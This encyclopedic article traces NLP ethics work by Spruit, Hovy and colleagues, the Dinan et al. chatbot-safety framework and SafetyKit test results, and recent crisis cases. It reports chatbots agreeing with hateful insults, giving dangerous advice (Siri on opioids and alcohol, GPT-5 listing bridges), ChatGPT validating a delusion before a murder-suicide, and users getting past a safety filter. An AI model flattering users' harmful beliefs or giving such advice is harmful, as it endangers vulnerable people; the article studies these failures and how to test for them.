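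In 2015 Spruit joined Technocrazy, a panel on the ethics of information technology at an Amsterdam festival. The following year she gave a talk at the Brainwash Festival, "Technologie zal ons tot slaaf maken" (Technology will enslave us), which featured in a television programme. She also wrote two essays for brainwash.nl, "Miskende genieën" (Unrecognised geniuses) and "Werkloosheid is ongewenst, toch?" (Unemployment is undesirable, isn't it?). Her thesis lists all of these without summaries, and the titles alone do not establish her views, since a speaker may choose a provocative claim to argue against it.

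### The 2017 workshop

The first ACL workshop on ethics in NLP took place on 4 April 2017. Hovy and Spruit organised it with Margaret Mitchell of Google, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, Michael Strube of the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research. According to the proceedings, ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), the invited speakers included computer scientists and a researcher on human rights and security. The organisers chose four papers for talks and paired each with a discussant from another area. Bloomberg and Google were among the sponsors.

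Several of the 13 papers addressed problems raised in the 2016 paper. Rachael Tatman studied gender and dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions, a case of exclusion in a widely used product. Two papers dealt with gender as a category, one of them on programs that guess an author's gender from their writing. Others covered automated scoring, clinical texts and health research on social media.

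Margot Mieskes found that 704 (40%) of 1,758 papers from five conferences published data. Many papers used material from the web, but few explained how they had handled potentially sensitive information, and links to datasets often stopped working soon after publication. Mieskes also cites a survey in which 77% of NLP researchers thought that calls for papers should include ethics, so there was already some demand for the discussion Hovy and Spruit wanted to start.

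### From a discussion to a checklist

Hovy, Mitchell and Strube were again among the organisers of a second workshop in 2018, but Spruit was not. Hutchinson lists the steps that followed. In 2020 EMNLP, a major NLP conference, reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, and in 2021 several conferences began to give authors extra space for ethical considerations. In 2022 the ACL's central reviewing service introduced a checklist on responsible research. It drew on a checklist from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and on other work in NLP, so the 2016 paper was at most one of several influences.

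Its influence on teaching is easier to trace. In *Practising responsibility*, Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025) cite it on dual use, a topic in the ethics course they designed at the University of Groningen. Their students also judge whether the ethics statements of published papers satisfy the checklist.

In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 checklist responses from EMNLP 2025 and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question, 44.9% of their justifications were poor or in bad faith, and many were very short or empty. Some papers may carry little risk, but the dual-use examples from 2016 are a reason for doubt, because the risk there came from what other people did with a useful technique.

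In 2018, Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a more specific remedy, the data statement. It accompanies a dataset and describes why its creators chose the texts, which variety of language they contain, who wrote them, who annotated them and in what situation. A company could see that a speech dataset contains few speakers of a certain dialect before building a telephone service for them. There is no clear evidence that the idea came from the 2016 paper, but data statements address exclusion directly, and Hovy and Prabhumoye recommend them for that purpose.

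Hovy and Prabhumoye also revised the categories themselves. They keep data, models and research design as sources of bias and add two more:

- **Annotation:** the people who label the training data may misread it. Annotators unfamiliar with a group's way of speaking have marked harmless banter as hate speech.
- **Input representations:** models turn words into numbers that reflect how people use them, including stereotypes. In one such representation, "woman" relates to "homemaker" as "man" does to "programmer".

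Hovy and Spruit place dual use under research design, along with an idea from Spruit's supervisor Ibo van de Poel, who treats introducing a new technology as an experiment on society. In this view, users of a language system resemble participants in a medical trial, which raises the question of whether they know about the experiment and can leave it.

Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *NLP for Social Good*, cite the 2016 paper as earlier work on the field's positive impact, a loose description because the paper is mainly about harm. In their analysis of 47,000 ACL papers across nine areas, research on AI harms and on inclusion grew fastest, while work on poverty, peacebuilding and the environment remained scarce.

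### Classifying harms by who suffers them

Bender made the main criticism of the categories in a 2020 lecture, *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*. She credited Hovy and Spruit with raising awareness among English-speaking NLP researchers, but described their paper as "not exhaustive, not a typology". She uses "typology" to mean a systematic classification along one or more dimensions, which helps people notice what is missing.

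Her own classification starts with the people affected. Some use a system by choice, while others have no alternative, such as callers who must get past a virtual agent to reach emergency services. Others never use it but are harmed by it, individually or as a community. She also includes those who help make the technology, either as paid annotators or by unwittingly supplying data.

This shows differences that the 2016 categories do not capture. If a voice assistant and an emergency line both fail to understand a dialect, both exclude its speakers, but only the emergency caller may die as a result. Bender also mentions a program that reveals someone's identity from their use of language. The harm there comes from a correct answer, so asking whether a false answer would be worse than none does not identify it. Annotators appear in the 2016 paper only in passing, but Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer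 and colleagues covered them in another work that year. Bender cites that work in a later lecture, *Societal Impact of NLP*, for the psychological harm of working with traumatic content.

Hovy and Spruit had claimed only to start a discussion, and Hovy and Prabhumoye call their revised overview "necessarily incomplete". These caveats answer the complaint that the list is not exhaustive, and Bender says hers isn't either. They do less to answer the complaint that the list lacks a system. A better defence is that the two classifications serve different purposes. Knowing that an emergency line excludes some callers shows how urgent the problem is, but an engineer still has to find out whether the fault lies in the data, the labels or the model.

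In *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) trace bias in language models to five centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia, and conclude that the only way to fix it is to address those social problems. If they are right, removing surplus sentences from a dataset does not address the cause of the bias.

But treating a symptom can still help people who use the system now. Hovy's slides describe a method in which a second program tries to guess an author's age, gender and location from the model's internal representation of a text, and the model is trained to make that guess fail. This raised the score for African-American Vernacular English from 71.7 to 77, but scores for the two age groups in the same comparison were around 90 or higher, so most of the gap remained.

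## Conversational AI safety with Facebook AI Research, 2021–2022

In 2021 Hovy and Spruit wrote together again, with five other researchers. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) discusses how researchers can find out whether a chatbot is likely to harm people, and how they should decide whether to release it. Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau worked at Facebook AI Research, Stevie Bergman in Facebook's Responsible AI team, and Gavin Abercrombie and Verena Rieser at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Spruit was not a Facebook employee. The paper lists her as "Independent Ethics Advisor at Populytics", and its funding notes do not mention her.

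There appears to be no public account of how Spruit joined the group. She may have met its members through a workshop on guidelines for releasing chatbots and benchmarks for testing them, which Dinan and Rieser chaired in October 2020. The call for participation, ACL's *1st Safety for Conversational AI workshop* (2020), does not name her as an organiser, speaker or panellist, though she may have attended. Four of her co-authors helped to organise a follow-up session in July 2021, but SIGDial's *Safety for E2E Conversational AI* (2021) does not list her either. Her earlier work with Hovy seems a likelier connection.

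### Three ways a chatbot can do harm

An end-to-end conversational model is a neural network that learns to produce replies directly from examples of dialogue, without hand-written intermediate steps. The examples don't need labels, so developers can train it on enormous numbers of conversations from sites such as Reddit and Twitter. The model also learns the insults and stereotypes in those conversations, and developers have little control over its replies.

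Dinan and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- In the Instigator effect, the chatbot produces harmful content. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 because it was producing offensive language.
- In the Yea-Sayer effect, it goes along with a user's harmful content. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women :(".
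- In the Impostor effect, it gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. In a 2018 study by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues, a participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks were allowed that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

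Cleaner training data helps mainly with the first of these failures. A reply such as "I agree with you" is hateful only when it answers a hateful statement. The paper cites an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data was less offensive but still responded badly to abuse. To avoid the other two failures, a system has to recognise what kind of situation it is in. The paper suggests adding a separate component that detects dangerous situations and then consults a human expert or gives a reply written by experts. This is a version of the no-answer option that Hovy and Spruit recommended in 2016.

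These categories are based on the chatbot's role in the conversation rather than the stages of research, as the 2016 categories were. That makes them easier to test for, but a developer who finds a Yea-Sayer still has to work out whether the data, the model or the evaluation method caused the problem. The authors suspect all three. Developers usually judged chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, neither of which measures safety.

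### Values that conflict and change

After finding these failures, developers still have to decide whether to release a chatbot, and people disagree about which harms matter and which benefits would justify them. The paper addresses this disagreement with value-sensitive design, in which developers consider people's values from the start. These values include anything people "consider important in life", such as companionship or privacy. Designers go back and forth between three tasks: thinking through whose values are at stake and how they conflict, studying people with surveys, interviews and experiments, and examining how the technology supports or hinders each value.

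The paper's running example is a chatbot that keeps lonely people company. Collecting intimate conversations might make it a better companion but reduce users' privacy. It might comfort millions of people and harm a handful, which a utilitarian would judge differently from someone who puts individual rights first. It might also tell people whatever they most want to hear. The authors ask whether such a system would need to be regulated like a drug or whether users should judge it for themselves.

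One technique for handling such conflicts, "value dams and flows", is to rule out whatever even a small group strongly opposes, then choose what many people value from the remaining options. If a few users object strongly to secret recording, for example, the designers drop it and choose the most comforting of the versions that ask permission. The outcome depends on whom they ask. The paper cites surveys in which white men rated the same behaviours as less risky than women and other men did, so a team of white men might not notice an objection that should have ruled out a design.

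Value-sensitive design also assumes that designers can identify the relevant values early on. Ibo van de Poel, who had supervised Spruit's doctorate, pointed out in 2018 that values change, and argued for adaptable, robust and flexible systems. Following him, Dinan and colleagues treat safety as the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values, which they call resilience, rather than as "the absence of risk". For example, a chatbot that told a lonely user to go out and meet friends was giving sensible advice in 2019, but during the Covid-19 lockdowns following that advice would have been illegal in many countries.

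This is close to Spruit's thesis, in which people who cannot calculate a risk can still stay responsive to those exposed to it, although the authors present the idea jointly. With this approach, someone has to experience a failure before developers can learn from it. That may be tolerable for a rude reply but is much harder to accept for advice about mixing opioids and alcohol.

### Deciding whether to release a model

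In 2020 Google cited safety as a reason for not releasing its chatbot Meena, which made the research hard to reproduce. Dinan and colleagues offer a framework for such decisions and illustrate it with a hypothetical team. The team has trained a model with several billion parameters on mostly English conversations from the internet. It has published a paper and now wants to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other academics can build on the work. The framework has eight parts:

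1. Intended use: the team wants to advance the field, but realises that someone could put the model into a product.
2. Audience: most users will speak English and know some machine learning, though the team can't easily predict how many there will be.
3. Envisioning impact: the team looks at what followed from similar research, and asks how a science fiction author would turn the project into a dystopia.
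4. Impact investigation: it measures how often the model behaves inappropriately, and in what circumstances.
5. Wider viewpoints: it consults researchers and potential users elsewhere, perhaps through a workshop.
6. Policies: it can choose a restrictive licence, share the weights only on request, or release the versions in stages. Handling requests takes time if many people apply.
7. Transparency: it publishes a model card, a short document that sets out the intended uses and the results of any safety tests.
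8. Feedback to model improvement: it monitors a web page where people can report problems, and may release a corrected version.

The authors do not say how much harm would be too much. They did not want the framework to be prescriptive, or to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances. Three of the seven worked for Facebook, which published its own chatbot models, so this leaning towards release also suited their employer.

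The last part fits the example poorly because once other people have copied the weights, the team can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. The paper acknowledges that the impact of open-sourcing may be hard to control. In its second case, a small demo on a website, the team can limit the number of users and revoke access if it discovers a new harm. If safety means being able to adapt, that is a strong reason to start with a demo.

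In September 2022 the same seven authors published a revised version of the framework as a separate paper, with Bergman as first author and Spruit as third. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie et al., 2022) adds advocacy groups to the people a team should consult and pays more attention to the drawbacks of safeguards. For example, a chatbot that avoids medical topics may miss a dangerous question, refuse a harmless one, or withhold the kind of general advice that public health websites offer. Bergman and colleagues describe their paper as theoretical and use hypothetical cases throughout, so it provides no evidence that teams make better decisions with the framework than without it.

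### Testing five chatbots

To help with the fourth part, the 2021 paper assembled existing tools into a set of automatic tests. The researchers tried the tests on two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot, Microsoft's DialoGPT, GPT-2 (a general language model from OpenAI that they adapted for conversation) and Kuki, a chatbot based largely on hand-written rules. Each responded to 180 prompts in each of four settings: friendly conversations, Twitter posts, messages already labelled unsafe, and conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

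Three tools then checked every reply: a list of offensive words, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe dialogue, and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged.

| Chatbot | Friendly | Twitter | Unsafe | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, small | 1.11 | 16.67 | 18.89 | 19.44 |
| BlenderBot, large | 2.78 | 15.00 | 28.33 | 23.33 |
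| DialoGPT | 8.89 | 13.33 | 44.44 | 19.44 |
| GPT-2 | 12.78 | 11.11 | 40.56 | 36.11 |
| Kuki | 6.11 | 9.44 | 26.67 | 9.44 |

DialoGPT had 16 replies flagged in the friendly setting and 80 in the unsafe one. The three tools did not all agree on any of those 80. Some flags were plainly wrong, such as when the classifier flagged a BlenderBot reply about preferring whiskey to wine. DialoGPT's lower score under provocation may not mean its replies were safer, because those conversations contained subtler insults, which the tools may have missed.

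Dinan and colleagues also checked the tools against 500 messages that people had labelled. The word list had a precision of 93.75%, meaning that nearly everything it flagged was unsafe, but its recall was 6.91%, which corresponds to catching 15 of the 217 unsafe messages. It classified 59.4% of all the messages correctly, barely better than the 56.6% for a tool that never flags anything. The classifier caught 107 of the unsafe messages but also flagged 45 safe ones. Dinan and colleagues therefore advised developers to read the replies themselves and not to rely on the scores.

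The Yea-Sayer test was even less reliable. The researchers gave each chatbot 510 insults about social groups and measured agreement in three ways: whether the reply had a positive tone, whether it lacked words such as "not", and whether a second classifier labelled it offensive in context. By these measures, DialoGPT agreed with 76%, 4% and 72% of the insults respectively. More than half of its replies began with "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase from Reddit, and went on to agree. The second measure counted these replies as disagreement because they contained "don't".

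Small changes in wording also altered the replies. DialoGPT endorsed the statement that lower-class people are ignorant, but rejected it when the user added "I think". A chatbot could therefore pass a test with one phrasing and fail it with another. The researchers knew of no open-source tool that could detect a request for help in a dangerous situation, so there was no test for the Impostor effect.

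### The SafetyKit paper

The group published the tests separately in May 2022 as *SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022). *SafetyKit* broadened the Impostor effect to cover any false impression of a system's nature or abilities that could lead to harm, including letting users believe it is human. It also added a fourth measure of agreement, a classifier trained to tell whether a reply agrees with what came before. By this measure, DialoGPT's agreement was 22%, which matched none of the other three results.

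To see which measure to trust, three authors labelled 75 replies and compared their majority view with each tool's results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the offensiveness classifier scored 0.61, the new classifier 0.30 and the tone measure 0.22. Looking for negative words scored −0.09, which showed no agreement. The three also decided that it was wrong to measure whether a chatbot agrees with a hateful remark, because a reply such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" doesn't agree but still isn't appropriate.

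Dinan and colleagues concluded that the tools could estimate the relative safety of chatbots but had serious shortcomings, especially for replies that are harmful only in context. They gave no overall score, to discourage developers from optimising for it, and warned that a top result was not enough to justify a release. They still included no Impostor test, since the right reply depends on the emergency and on who is asking.

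Many of the limits they acknowledge are examples of what Hovy and Spruit had called exclusion. The tests are in English and rely on judgements mostly from American crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets may label tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, and the word list includes terms that LGBTQ+ people use about themselves. A chatbot could therefore improve its score by avoiding the way some of its users speak.

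Dinkar (2023), a researcher at Heriot-Watt, cites both 2022 papers and calls for safety research on real conversations instead of "(brittle) performance on carefully curated datasets". This criticism is of the field in general, but it applies to SafetyKit's fixed prompts. Dinkar also suggests unit tests, quick automatic checks like SafetyKit's, as a possible standard for public chatbots.

### How Meta used the tests

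Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, ran the tests on two of its own systems in 2022. *OPT* (2022) describes a language model with 175 billion parameters. At least a quarter of its replies were unsafe in every setting except the friendly one, and 57% of its replies to unsafe messages were unsafe. The developers concluded that anyone using it for dialogue should first train it further on carefully chosen conversations. They called the technology premature for commercial deployment and gave only researchers access to the largest model, under a non-commercial licence.

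*OPT* cites the 2021 paper on the risks of deployment and thanks Dinan for discussing responsible release. Restricted access and a published training logbook also match two parts of the framework. But the paper credits its approach to guidance from the Partnership on AI and the American standards institute NIST, so the framework was at most one influence.

Meta then built a chatbot on this model, described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Its largest version did better than the other models in three settings. It gave unsafe replies to 1.1% of friendly prompts but to 27.8% of provocative ones. In the same tests, the underlying OPT model replied unsafely to 39% of unsafe messages, well below the 57% in Meta's earlier report. The two teams prompted the model differently, which probably explains the gap.

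The public demo of *BlenderBot 3* was open to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. It had prepared messages for self-harm and medical topics, and users could report bad replies. They marked 0.16% of the largest model's 9,197 messages as rude or inappropriate, far below any of its test scores. User reports and tests measure different things, because most people don't try to provoke a chatbot and many who see a bad reply won't report it. The developers acknowledged that users could still get past the safety filter.

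### Agreement and crisis advice in current chatbots

Chatbots have become far more capable since then, but the Yea-Sayer and Impostor effects persist. The Yea-Sayer effect is a harmful case of what researchers now call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article by psychiatrists and other researchers, describes a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. In the preceding months, ChatGPT had at several points appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him.

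They also describe a test of how models respond to people in crisis. GPT-5 had instructions to act as a therapist, and when a user who had just lost a job asked for a list of tall bridges, it supplied one. This fits both meanings of the Impostor effect, since the model was acting as a professional and missed a sign of suicidal thoughts that a professional should notice.

Individual cases cannot show how common such harm is, or whether it would have happened without a chatbot, so Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to collect reports systematically. There is stronger evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem, and in October 2025 it published tests using conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

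SafetyKit could not have detected this. Some of its prompts include several earlier messages, but the tools judge only the chatbot's single new reply. Suppose a user mentions a suspicion about a neighbour, and the chatbot says it sounds worrying. Two days later the user is certain, and the chatbot helps list the evidence. Each reply might pass on its own, although together they have strengthened a delusion. Morrin and colleagues point out that harmful spirals often involve hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

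Newer tests follow the conversation as it develops. Psychosis-bench uses 12-turn scenarios, and a second model scores whether each reply challenges, continues or amplifies a delusion, whether it enables harm, and whether it offers help. Another test, SIM-VAIL, combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, in conversations of up to ten turns. Both can show when a chatbot starts to go wrong, but their conversations are much shorter than the ones that worry clinicians.

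Morrin and colleagues also question abrupt refusals, in which a chatbot stops engaging as soon as someone mentions suicide. In psychotherapy, ending treatment too early is associated with worse outcomes, and an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt help that was working. They accept that this does not prove that chatbot refusals are harmful, but it is relevant to the expert-written replies that Spruit and her co-authors recommended. A message with an emergency number is better than dangerous advice, but if it ends the conversation, the user may be left alone during a crisis.

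Two people can write the same words in very different states of mind, so even a complete transcript has limits. Morrin and colleagues therefore propose asking users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. They also propose tracking users' sleep and behaviour afterwards.
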